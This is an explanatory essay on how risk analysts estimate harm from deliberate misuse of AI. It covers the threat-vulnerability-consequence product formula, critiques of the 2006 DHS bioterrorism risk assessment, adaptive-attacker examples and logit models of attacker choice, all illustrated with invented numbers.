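# Risk models and attacker-choice models for AI misuse

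## Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk models for AI misuse estimate how much harm people will intentionally cause with AI, excluding accidents and malfunctions. Many of these models draw on counterterrorism and engineering, where analysts break a danger into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates. A second family, attacker-choice models, draws on economics and decision theory. These models represent an attacker as choosing among several options and tending to take the one he values most.

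When an AI developer tests a new model before release and finds that it gives useful help with one kind of attack, the developer needs to estimate how much more harm to expect, and from whom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Anthropic, for instance, had no definitive evidence that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's capability thresholds, but could not exclude that further testing would show it had. Findings like these concern what a model can do, but the harm to expect also depends on who would use it, how often, and with what result.

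A threat actor is a person or organisation that might carry out an attack, such as a terrorist cell, a ransomware gang or a lone graduate student. A route is a kind of attack the actor can choose, such as a biological attack, a cyberattack or a bombing with conventional explosives. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. Baseline risk is the harm expected without that help, though analysts define the baseline differently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines it as the risk from actors who make little or no use of AI. Some companies instead use marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

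### The product formula

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) gives an early and careful statement of the standard formula. The monograph, written by Henry Willis, Andrew Morral, Terrence Kelly and Jamison Jo Medby for the US research organisation RAND, defines three quantities that an analyst could in principle measure.

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period, for example the chance that a city's football stadium suffers a radiological attack this year. A person counts as a threat only if he has both the intent and the capability to do damage. Vulnerability is the probability that an attack does damage once someone has launched it. A hotel and a fortified military base might be equally likely to face a car bomb, but the bomb is more likely to achieve its aim at the hotel. Consequence is the damage to expect from an attack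 that succeeds. The product of the three is the expected harm from that kind of attack:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

= P(attack) × P(damage | attack) × E(damage | attack and damage)

P stands for a probability, E for an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and the vertical bar for "given". Threat can also be a yearly rate, which suits crimes such as fraud that are attempted thousands of times a year, because a probability cannot exceed one. Multiplying attempts per year by successes per attempt and deaths per success then gives deaths per year. The same calculation works in money, but combining deaths and dollars into a single figure requires deciding how to weigh one against the other, which RAND treats as a value judgement for the public and policymakers.

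The three-part scheme spread through the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In its National Strategy for Homeland Security, the White House planned to measure risk by matching threats with vulnerabilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Assessment in the President's National Strategy for Homeland Security* noted at the time. Two years later, Moteff (2004) organised *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a briefing for Congress, around threats, vulnerabilities and consequences.

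The formula gained practical importance through a dispute over grants. In fiscal year 2004 Wyoming received about $28 per resident in state homeland security money and New York about $4, and the 9/11 Commission asked that aid be based on risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007) describes how the allocation rule changed. Until 2003 officials in effect equated risk with population. For the next two years they added threat, critical infrastructure and population density, and from fiscal year 2006 they multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. A crowded city that nobody wants to attack gets a high score when the factors are added, but a score of zero when they are multiplied, because any zero factor makes the product zero.

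Applying it was harder. For 2007 the department could not tell cities apart by vulnerability and in effect set that factor to one for every city. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged the framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence suitable but found shortcomings in how the department applied it.

### A worked example

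Take two routes, with invented numbers.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths if successful | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.01 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Route 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 1,000 | 200 |

Route 1 is the larger risk, even though at these rates someone attempts it on average once a century and succeeds once in 2,000 years, while Route 2 succeeds every five years. Expected value puts the two on one scale by averaging over a very long run. RAND acknowledges that this average can misrepresent rare and extreme events, but uses it anyway, partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of the extremes depend heavily on assumptions.

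An analyst gets the total risk by adding the risks of the routes. The department's bioterrorism assessment did this for biological agents. It multiplied the probability of each agent's use by the expected consequence, summed the products, and reported each agent's share of the sum, according to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Calculated the same way, the two routes here total 700 expected deaths a year, and route 1 accounts for 71% of them. Adding the risks assumes that they are independent of one another.

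Now suppose a new AI model doubles the chance of success on route 1, from 5% to 10%. Expected deaths on that route rise from 500 to 1,000 a year, and the total rises to 1,200. A developer using the marginal-risk baseline would attribute fewer of the additional deaths to the new model. If models already on the market had raised the chance of success to 8%, they would account for 300 of the additional 500 deaths, and the new release would account for 200.

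Both answers assume that attempts stay at 0.01 a year, but that number could change. It equals the number of people able to carry out the attack times the attempt rate, which is the share of those people who try in a given year. Suppose 1,000 people are able to attempt route 1 and the attempt rate is one in 100,000, which gives 0.01 attempts a year. If the model brings the attack within reach of another 4,000 people, and they are as inclined to try and as likely to succeed as the first 1,000, attempts rise to 0.05 a year and expected deaths to 5,000. Both assumptions about the newcomers are very uncertain. There could just as well be nobody among them who wants to kill a million people, in which case the larger pool adds no risk. Doubling the success chance doubles the risk only if the size of the pool and the attempt rate stay the same.

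### What the evidence on AI measures

Researchers have produced a good deal of evidence about dangerous uses of AI since the early 2020s. Most of it bears on vulnerability.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Factor it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and other capability tests | Whether a model can answer expert questions or complete a step of an attack | Vulnerability, indirectly |
| Trials with human participants | How much better people do a task with the model than without it | Vulnerability, and how many people are able to try |
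| Tests of safeguards | How easily a user gets help that the model should refuse | Vulnerability |
| Tests of biological design tools | Whether the tools can design agents more harmful than natural ones | Consequence |
| Incident reports and threat intelligence | What detected attackers have done with AI | Threat, with weak attribution |

Capability tests don't directly measure the chance of success used in the formula, because an attack normally takes several steps. The *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), the US Department of Homeland Security's official list of definitions, gives a small example. An attacker has to get past the guards, who fail to stop him 10% of the time, and then past the security equipment, which fails 30% of the time. His chance of success is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If AI raised the second figure to 60%, the chance would double to 6%. But if attackers already managed a step 90% of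 the time, a model that made it certain would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. How much a high test score matters therefore depends on which step the test resembles. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That is an impressive result on one part of the work, but it doesn't show how often people fail for other reasons, such as not getting hold of the equipment or the regulated materials.

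Someone therefore has to convert benchmark scores into probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has specialists estimate how each factor in the risk model would change at a given score. Analysts then draw many random samples from the specialists' ranges to get a distribution for the overall risk. The result has the right units, but its accuracy depends on how well the specialists judge what a benchmark score means in a laboratory or on a network.

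Trials with human participants, usually called uplift studies, come closer. Researchers set two groups the same task, give one the model and the other only the internet, and compare their performance. They can't legally or safely use real weapons, so they tend to use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Results up to early 2026 were mixed. Earlier studies found no effect or a small one, often too small to distinguish from chance, but a later study found that the model helped substantially on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

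None of these trials can measure threat, and better trials would not change this, because the organisers recruit the participants and assign them the task. Since everyone in the study attempts it, the trials measure the probability of success given an attempt, which is the definition of vulnerability. Threat depends on both capability and intent. A trial in which novices succeed does suggest that more people are now able to try, but it provides no evidence about intent, because the participants were volunteers doing what a researcher asked.

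The rules that companies set for themselves also have this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer's framework that sets its danger thresholds at the point where a model gives "material uplift" to, for example, a non-expert who wants a chemical or biological weapon. The framework proposes to assess uplift with controlled trials but doesn't define how much uplift is "material", and the evaluators mark it down for that. Defining the amount would improve the framework, but it would still set a level of vulnerability and leave the number of attempts unspecified.

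The closest thing to direct evidence of attempts is the record of incidents. AI companies increasingly report that criminals and state-linked groups use their models in cyber operations. Bengio and colleagues caution that such reports rarely allow confident attribution, because a rise in attacks may reflect either help from AI or better detection. When attacks are rare, there are few incidents to count. The Congressional Research Service said that risk analysis in homeland security lagged behind insurance mainly because there was no rich history of terrorist attacks to draw on and because terrorists adapt.

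Cyber analysts have gone furthest in dividing uplift to match the terms of the formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack bigger and better defended victims). These correspond roughly to vulnerability, threat and consequence, respectively. The paper defines volume uplift by how many attacks actors *can* launch, not how many they will, although the two numbers may be fairly close for a criminal who makes money on each attack.

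The same difficulty makes it hard to answer the developer's question of "from whom". Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly makes novices capable of harm. In the formula, helping experts raises the chance of success among people who could already try, while helping novices increases the number who could try. The second effect could be far larger than the first or close to zero, depending on how often the newcomers make an attempt. RAND reached a similar view of terrorism in 2005. Engineers can study vulnerability much as they study the failure of a reactor, but threat was probably the greatest source of uncertainty because it depends on goals and motives about which experts frequently disagree.

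### Where a model of choice comes in

One response is to derive the number of attempts from what attackers want, rather than guess it. This requires a measure of utility, a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome, with preferred outcomes getting higher numbers. Utility need not be an amount of money or pleasure, and it implies no approval. A terrorist may put a high utility on a large number of deaths, while a fraudster puts a high utility on income and probably a negative one on deaths, which would bring him police attention and no benefit. Since an attacker does not know whether his plan will work, he weights the utility of each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is. The sum is the plan's expected utility, and an attacker-choice model assumes that he leans towards plans for which it is high, after allowing for the money and effort they require.

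On this view, threat depends on the other two factors. An AI model that makes route 1 easier also makes it more attractive, at least to people who want what route 1 delivers, and some of them may switch from route 2. The effect can be large even if very few switch. In the worked example, the success chance on route 1 has already doubled to 10%. Suppose that one in fifty of the attempts on route 2 moves to route 1, and that the people who switch do as well there as anyone else. Attempts on route 1 then rise from 0.01 to 0.02 a year, and expected deaths across both routes are 2,196 a year, compared with 1,200 if nobody had switched.

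Defensive measures can produce the same pattern, which the *Risk Lexicon* calls threat shifting. For example, barriers around one of several neighbouring government buildings may lead attackers to pick a building without them. DHS adds that a shift can increase risk if the adversary turns to an attack that is more likely to succeed or does more damage. Unlike barriers, AI makes an option easier, but the attacker compares his options in both cases.

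A model of attacker choice replaces one unknown, the number of attempts, with several: what the attacker believes about his chances, what he values, and what each plan would require of him. This helps only if analysts can learn more about those things than about attempts directly. They have some evidence about terrorist groups, which publish their aims and leave a record of the weapons they chose, and about criminals, who leave a record of what they were paid. But nobody has a comparable record of attempts to kill a million people with the help of AI.

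## Where the product formula fails

The product formula needs only three estimates for each kind of attack, which is a good reason to use it if its answers are roughly right. Between 2008 and 2011, several American risk analysts argued that its answers for terrorism often are not. Better data would resolve some of their objections, but others would apply even if every estimate were accurate.

### Factors that move together

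Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a terrorist group has recruited a trained chemist. With the chemist, the group has an 80% chance of attempting an attack this year, and an attempt has an 80% chance of success. Without him, both chances are 20%. Threat (the chance of an attempt) and vulnerability (the chance that an attempt succeeds) each average 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the chance of a successful attack is 64% with the chemist and 4% without him, which averages 34%.

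The error can also go the other way. If the authorities guard a target well in exactly the circumstances in which terrorists want to attack it, threat is 0.8 when vulnerability is 0.2, and the reverse. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.16 in both cases, while the product of the averages is still 0.25. In general,

average of (T × V) = average T × average V + covariance of T and V

where T is threat and V is vulnerability. The covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here it is 0.09 in the first example and −0.09 in the second.

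The error grows when most of the danger lies in an unlikely case. Suppose the group has its chemist in only one case in a hundred, and both probabilities are 50% with the chemist and 0.1% without. Multiplying the averages gives a chance of about 0.004%, but the true chance is 0.25%, roughly 70 times higher. Similarly, a few unusually skilled groups may well account for most of the risk of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks.

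The formula is still correct as RAND defined it. RAND's vulnerability is the chance of damage given an attack, and a group with a chemist attacks more often. The mistake was averaging vulnerability over the two cases instead of over the attempts. In the first example, four-fifths of the attempts come from the case with the chemist, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Multiplying this by the 0.5 chance of an attempt gives the correct 0.34.

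This mistake is easy to make because different people estimate the factors. Intelligence analysts judge who might attack, while engineers inspect buildings. In their 2010 review, the National Academies found that the department's teams had often worked from different assumptions and for different reasons, which made it very difficult to combine their results. Trials of AI uplift have a similar weakness, since the volunteers may be more or less skilled than the people who would attempt a real attack.

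### Scores, rankings and money

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) identifies several limitations in the methods US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. One is the failure to adjust for such correlations. Another is that the risks can't simply be added together. If a hospital has two power lines and can run on either, losing one does no harm, but losing both may kill patients. An analyst who scores each line separately and adds the scores will miss this.

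A high score also doesn't show where to spend money. The two invented routes in the earlier worked example have 500 and 200 expected deaths a year. If the same budget would prevent 5% of the deaths on route 1 or half of those on route 2, it would save 25 lives on route 1 or 100 on route 2, so the lower-ranked route should get the money. An analyst can avoid this problem by running the formula for before and after the spending and comparing the results. But then the estimates for after the spending also have to be right, and attackers may have changed their plans by then.

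Cox also objected that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. In one example that the National Academies reviewed, officials used invented data for part of downtown Chicago to show a regional vulnerability index moving from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, and claimed a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant 31% fewer expected deaths, 31% lower losses or something else. They added that if the index was accurate only to within 20%, the two values could just as easily be reversed. This complaint about the index is fair, but it wouldn't apply to a product of three well-defined quantities.

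Cox's remaining objection was that terrorists adapt. Assigning probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how he pursues his goals can give ambiguous or mistaken estimates. Cox preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

The 2010 review accepted much of this. Its committee approved of the three factors as a framework but concluded that multiplying them is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the factors are usually not independent and because of feedbacks, in which a choice that affects one factor also changes the others. Conditional estimates like the 0.68 above account for the dependence, but the committee saw no comparably simple way to represent the feedbacks.

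The same committee accepted multiplying the three factors for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, and rated the department's models of those hazards near the state of the art. Flood analysts estimate the threat from records of river flow, the vulnerability from models of the levees, and the consequence from property data. Their results can still be off by a factor of three to ten or more, so imprecision alone doesn't disqualify the terrorism estimates. Terrorism differs from these hazards because attackers can look for the weakest defenses. Norman Rasmussen, for whom the 1975 reactor safety study that later assessments built on is named, warned in 1976 that the study's assumption of random failures would not hold for deliberate human action.

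### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The Department of Homeland Security nevertheless modeled its assessment of bioterrorism on reactor safety. Its 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment used probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that multiplies probabilities along chains of events and sums the expected harm. The assessment is classified, but *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, explains how it worked.

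The analysts drew the possible course of an attack as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. The 2006 tree had 17 stages. The first stage set how often terrorists begin an attack, the second which of eight types of target they choose, and the third which of 28 biological agents they use. Later stages covered acquiring, producing and transporting the agent, and included several points at which the authorities might intervene. The last stage covered detection. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path.

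Suppose, using invented numbers, that terrorists choose a certain target with probability 0.25 and, given that target, a certain agent with probability 0.1. They produce the agent with probability 0.4 and escape interception with probability 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.005 for the scenario, so if it would kill 10,000 people, it adds 50 expected deaths. The real tree had up to 192,928 scenarios for a single agent. Even given the choice of agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands or more.

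Specialists gave an expected value and a range for the probability of every branch. The committee understood that most of these specialists worked for the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio, while the department has said that intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities for terrorists' choices. Software drew 500 sets of branch probabilities from the ranges and solved the tree for each set. Separate models of how an agent spreads, how people fall ill and how doctors respond estimated the deaths. The main product was a chart that ranked the 28 agents by their share of total expected deaths, with an uncertainty band for each.

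In such a tree, "the terrorists choose this agent" and "the batch fails" are both branches with probabilities attached, and the computer draws both at random. But a batch fails for physical reasons, while terrorists choose an agent because of what they expect it to achieve.

At the agent stage, a full set of answers would have taken 896 separate estimates, because the first two stages lead to 32 points at which a group might select an agent, and each point has 28 branches. Washburn (2008) reports in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, a reviewer's memo to the committee, that the department instead asked the experts for one figure per agent, described as an input on terrorists' known preferences, and spread it proportionally over the 32 points. It then adjusted the figures with formulas that took account of the agent's lethality, among other things. Washburn questioned how an expert who already knew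 an agent's lethality should answer, since the formulas would count lethality twice if he had allowed for it in his figure.

The experts' answers put 80% of the selection probability on three of the 28 agents, and Washburn judged that the selection probabilities strongly influenced the final chart. A reader couldn't tell whether an agent ranked high because it was deadly or because a few experts thought terrorists were likely to choose it.

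The tree also has a less obvious version of the chemist problem. The software drew the probabilities at different points independently, but a skilled group would do better than expected at several steps together. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the group is equally likely to be skilled, with a 0.8 chance of managing each step, or unskilled, with a 0.2 chance. Multiplying the average chances gives about 3%, but the true figure is 16%. The department's tree did let later probabilities depend on earlier outcomes, which would capture some of this effect. An analyst modeling an AI assistant that helps with every stage of a plan would need to capture it too.

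### Choices as random events

The committee's main criticism was that the department had asked experts to estimate the probability that terrorists would choose a course of action, when it should have derived that probability from a model of the terrorists' decision. To estimate it directly, the experts would have to understand the whole decision, including all its alternatives and outcomes, and the committee saw no evidence of analysis at that level. Fixed probabilities were also poorly suited to opponents who can watch what the United States does and respond.

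The National Academies observed that if scientists discovered an agent was far more or less effective than they had believed, the expected deaths in the assessment would change, but the probability that terrorists choose that agent would not. The same holds for AI uplift. If a new model made one agent much easier to produce, an analyst could raise the production probability, but the probability of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same in the tree until someone asked the experts for a new estimate.

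The committee also criticized the rescaling. It imagined that cheap detectors and better emergency measures cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level. The figures in the chart would not change, because each agent's share of the total would stay the same. Ranking by agent also undervalues measures that work against many agents at once. Washburn observed that most contagious diseases ranked low individually, which made it easy to overlook an action that would help against all of them.

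The assessment also contained an arithmetical mistake. Some terrorists would keep attacking until stopped, so it needed the expected number of attacks in each series. If each further attack succeeds with probability 0.9, the right answer is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and its correction gave 91.

A later chapter of the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed several models that treat terrorists as decision-makers. The report recommended that nobody base decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected the deficiencies in it.

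In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) called most of the recommendations actionable but rejected the review's conclusion. The committee's interim report had described the method as "adequate but incomplete", and DHS couldn't see what had changed since then. It wrote that it had explained its rescaling at the first meeting and that its White House customers wanted relative risk. It accepted that one formula was wrong but argued that this didn't affect the results, because the faulty factor cancelled when the analysts divided by the total. That defence works for the ranking, but it also means that the chart could not have revealed the error or shown how large the danger was.

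The department had a better case on terrorists' decisions. It said the intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision processes before giving their probabilities, and had considered the likely consequences. The committee's statement that the probabilities were independent of consequences therefore looks too strong, especially as Washburn describes a formula that included lethality. But the department could not recompute those judgements when circumstances changed, because the reasoning behind them was in the analysts' heads.

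DHS also objected that the alternative models, in which the terrorist picks the most damaging attack, assume that he knows which one that is. It argued that even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of work on such models. A realistic model would need the consequences as the terrorist perceives them, and nobody had that data. The committee did not really dispute this. It wrote that its approach did not require predicting what terrorists would do and would give a conservative estimate of risk, based on attacks designed to cause harm. Both sides agreed that the proposed models lean towards the worst case, but disagreed about whether that was a good basis for policy.

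To support its results, the department cited a simpler scoring exercise it had run in parallel, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement offers some reassurance about the mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about what terrorists would do, because both analyses came from the same programme and neither was tested against real attacks.

The argument continued in the journals with many of the same people. In 2010 Barry Ezell, Steve Bennett, Detlof von Winterfeldt and two co-authors defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Bennett had managed the assessment programme, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt had written a technical note for the department's reply. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had sat on the National Academies committee, and Cox had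 raised the 2008 objections.

Ezell and his co-authors held that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the person stating it knows, whether the event is a terrorist's choice, a storm or a valve failure. As a point about probability, this is hard to fault. Someone who doesn't know which city a terrorist will attack can still assign a probability to each and bet accordingly. Brown and Cox granted that the logic seems impeccable for a single decision-maker, but they objected that the attacker acts on his own information, which may differ from the defender's and may even include the defender's analysis.

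### When the attacker sees the ranking

Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender is probably ready for them. He also avoids the bottom two, which look too hard, and carries out the third. His response to the ranking has made it wrong, because the two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

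A different attacker does not know which attack would work and chooses whichever one the defender considers most likely to succeed, which makes the defender's ranking self-fulfilling. Brown and Cox remark that a random number generator would have done as well as the experts, since the attacker would have followed any list.

Both examples require the attacker to see the analysis or guess it. The 2006 assessment was secret, which weakens the argument in that case. AI companies often publish their findings about what a new model can do, so an attacker could learn them more easily. Even then, an attacker would probably not follow the findings as closely as the attackers in these examples do, so the examples are best read as proof that a ranking can change what it predicts.

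Brown and Cox also describe an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day and who strikes only when it reaches some minimum. If that chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100% on a given day, an attacker who insists on at least 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who insists on at least 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. An engineer who tested the target on randomly chosen days would estimate a 50% chance of success. The probability of success given an attack therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, which also determines how often he attacks. Records of past attacks would reflect that patience, so better data would help, but only while attackers stay as patient as they were.

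### An attacker who does his own research

Secrecy doesn't help in the paper's main example. An attacker has the resources for one of two plans and wants only to succeed. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the death toll of either to 200,000.

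Under a conventional analysis, the attacker is certain to choose plan B, so all defensive spending should go towards stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. Otherwise he falls back on A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only against B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the defence between A and B saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

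| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker can't research B | Lives saved if he can |
|---|---|---|
| B only, heavily | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Both, lightly | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The better defence thus depends on a fact missing from the original estimates. Some research by the attacker would make no difference, however. If the attacker could only refine B's chance to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25, B would always remain the better option, and the defender would be right to concentrate on B.

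Brown and Cox give three pairs of attack probabilities, one for each assumption about what the attacker can learn. The last two columns follow from their numbers.

| What the attacker can find out | Probability of A | Probability of B | No attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Whether each will work (A preferred if both do) | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

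All three pairs fit what the defender knows, and together they form an uncertainty set. The paper recommends choosing the defence with the best worst-case result across such a set.

They also claim that the risk to the defender is lowest in the last row, because a well-informed attacker gives up on hopeless plans. That row does have the fewest attempts, but not the least harm. An attacker who can check both plans never wastes an attempt, so he succeeds 72% of the time overall, compared with 60% for one who has to guess. An AI model that helped someone find the flaws in his plan could likewise reduce the number of attempts the authorities see while increasing the number that succeed.

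The example assumes that the attacker cares only about success. If he instead wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see that only B was protected, he would switch to A, which would cause an expected 300,000 deaths compared with 60,000 from B. The case for splitting the defence would then hold even if he did no research.

In a last example, the defender has records of about two thousand attacks, in which type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B 11%. He concludes that he is much more vulnerable to A. The attackers know, but he does not, that elite and ordinary members carried out different attacks.

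| Attackers | Type A: attempts | Type A: success | Type B: attempts | Type B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 1,000 | 50% | 11 | 91% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 10% |
| All | 1,100 | 46% | 1,011 | 11% |

Type B works better for both groups, but it looks worse in the totals because ordinary members made nearly all the type B attempts. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, and the remedy is to break the data down by attacker. If the defender strengthens protection against A and the attackers move to B, each group succeeds about twice as often as before. An analyst who pooled novices and experts when estimating success with an AI model would have the same problem, and might have far fewer cases with which to detect it.

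### What better estimates can repair

For a fixed situation, the formula gives the right answer in all these examples. When the attacker can research plan B, he attempts B with probability 0.6 and, having checked, always succeeds. He attempts A with probability 0.4 and succeeds 30% of the time. Multiplying and adding gives 0.72, which is correct. An analyst who kept the original 60% for B's success would get 0.48, because that input is wrong. On RAND's definitions, the product is a rule of probability theory that holds whatever the attacker does, so Ezell and his co-authors were right to that extent.

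To get the correct inputs, though, someone first had to work out what the attacker would learn and then do, and the formula did not help with that. This limitation matters most when something changes. A new safeguard or AI model may alter the number of attempts as well as vulnerability, and accurate estimates of today's three factors don't show by how much. This objection defeats the formula as a guide to decisions because refining the three estimates would not resolve it. A careful analyst can fix the other faults, which are correlated factors, pooled data and a mistaken equation, and still use a product formula.

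Invented examples are enough to refute the claim that terrorism needs no special treatment, but only evidence can show how much the defect matters in practice. If terrorists mostly stick to the weapons they know, last decade's attempt rates may be accurate enough, and a model that assumes clever adaptation would add error. The critics had little evidence on this. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* for the claim that experts' probabilities for the actions of foreign leaders and combatants tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. If that is right, it undermines the department's threat estimates. It is also a problem for models of the attacker's decision, which rely on someone's judgment of what the attacker wants and believes.

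## Calculating an attacker's choice

An analyst can derive attack probabilities instead of asking experts for them. The analyst first calculates the attacker's expected utility for each route, then uses a choice rule to convert these utilities into probabilities.

### Three routes

Suppose a small group is choosing between a biological attack, a cyberattack and a bombing with conventional explosives. The expected utility of each attack is its chance of success times the value of success, minus its cost, which covers money, effort and the risk of arrest. The numbers are invented, and values and costs are in the same arbitrary units.

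| Route | Chance of success, as the group sees it | Value of success | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.01 | 100 | 10 | −9 |
| Cyber | 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Conventional | 0.6 | 30 | 5 | 13 |

The group would value a successful biological attack more than three times as much as a successful bombing. But it expects a biological attack to fail 99 times in 100, so the attempt has a negative expected value. The calculation gives failure a value of zero, which would be wrong for a group that fears ridicule or wants publicity even from a failed attack.

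The group's estimate of its chances may be badly wrong. If it believed that the biological attack had a 40% chance of success, the attack's expected utility would be 30, making it the group's best option, although 99 attempts in 100 would still fail. For each route, an analyst therefore needs both the probability the attacker believes, to predict the choice, and the true probability, to calculate the harm.

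### From utilities to probabilities

The simplest rule is that the attacker always takes the best option, which here means he bombs with probability one. This fits the usual definition of a rational actor, but it makes the forecast depend on knowing a terrorist group's values more precisely than anyone does. If the group valued a successful bombing at 12 instead of 30, bombing would still be slightly better than a cyberattack. At 11, the cyberattack would be better, and the forecast would change from a certain bombing to a certain cyberattack.

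Under the logit rule, better options are more likely but not certain:

P(i) = exp(λU_i) / Σ exp(λU_j)

U_i is the expected utility of option i, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter λ sets how closely choices follow utilities. With λ = 0.2, the exponentials are 0.17 for the biological option, 1.49 for cyber and 13.46 for conventional, which add up to 15.12. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 1.1%, 9.9% and 89.0%.

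A low λ can mean that attackers choose carelessly, or that they choose carefully for reasons the analyst can't see. Its size also depends on the units, because doubling every value and cost has the same effect as doubling λ. An analyst therefore can't borrow λ from another study and has to estimate it from a record of choices. An accurate estimate matters most for the rare options. The last column below assumes that a successful biological attack would kill a million people and that the true chance of success is 1%.

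| λ | Biological | Cyber | Conventional | Expected deaths from the biological route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3,333 |
| 0.05 | 17.4% | 30.2% | 52.4% | 1,743 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 9.9% | 89.0% | 109 |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 3.6% | 96.3% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 barely changes the forecast for bombings but cuts the expected deaths from biological attacks by a factor of eight. A record of thirty past attacks would probably not be enough to tell which value of λ is right. It would contain about three cyberattacks if λ is 0.2 and about one if λ is 0.3, and most likely no biological attacks in either case.

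The attacker's values matter even more. Suppose the attacker wants only money, so that success is worth 100 on the cyber route and 0 on the biological and conventional routes. With the same chances of success, costs and λ = 0.2, the utilities become −10 for biological, 26 for cyber and −5 for conventional, and the attacker chooses cyber with probability 99.7%. Forecasts of this kind therefore depend heavily on evidence about what attackers want.

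### The option of not attacking

The logit formula divides all the probability among the listed options, so if every option is an attack, an attack is certain. Suppose the police make every route harder, raising each cost by 20. All three utilities become negative, but the shares don't change, because the formula depends only on differences between utilities. The analyst can fix this by adding "no attack" to the list, here with a utility of zero.

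| | Biological | Cyber | Conventional | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 1.0% | 9.3% | 83.5% | 6.2% |
| Every cost 20 higher | 0.2% | 2.1% | 19.3% | 78.3% |

Setting the value of not attacking to zero may suit a group that has already organised itself to attack, but most people value the alternatives much more. To reproduce the attempt rate of one in 100,000 from the earlier worked example, with the original costs and λ = 0.2, not attacking would have to be worth about 71, more than five times as much as the bombing. Nobody can observe that value directly, so an analyst would have to infer it from the attempt rate. The model therefore can't supply the number of attempts on its own and can only estimate how a known number would change if the routes changed.

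### Where the logit rule misleads

In a logit model, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the utilities of those two options. So if one option disappears, the others absorb its share in proportion to the shares they already had. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it makes the model's predictions unreliable when some options resemble each other more than others.

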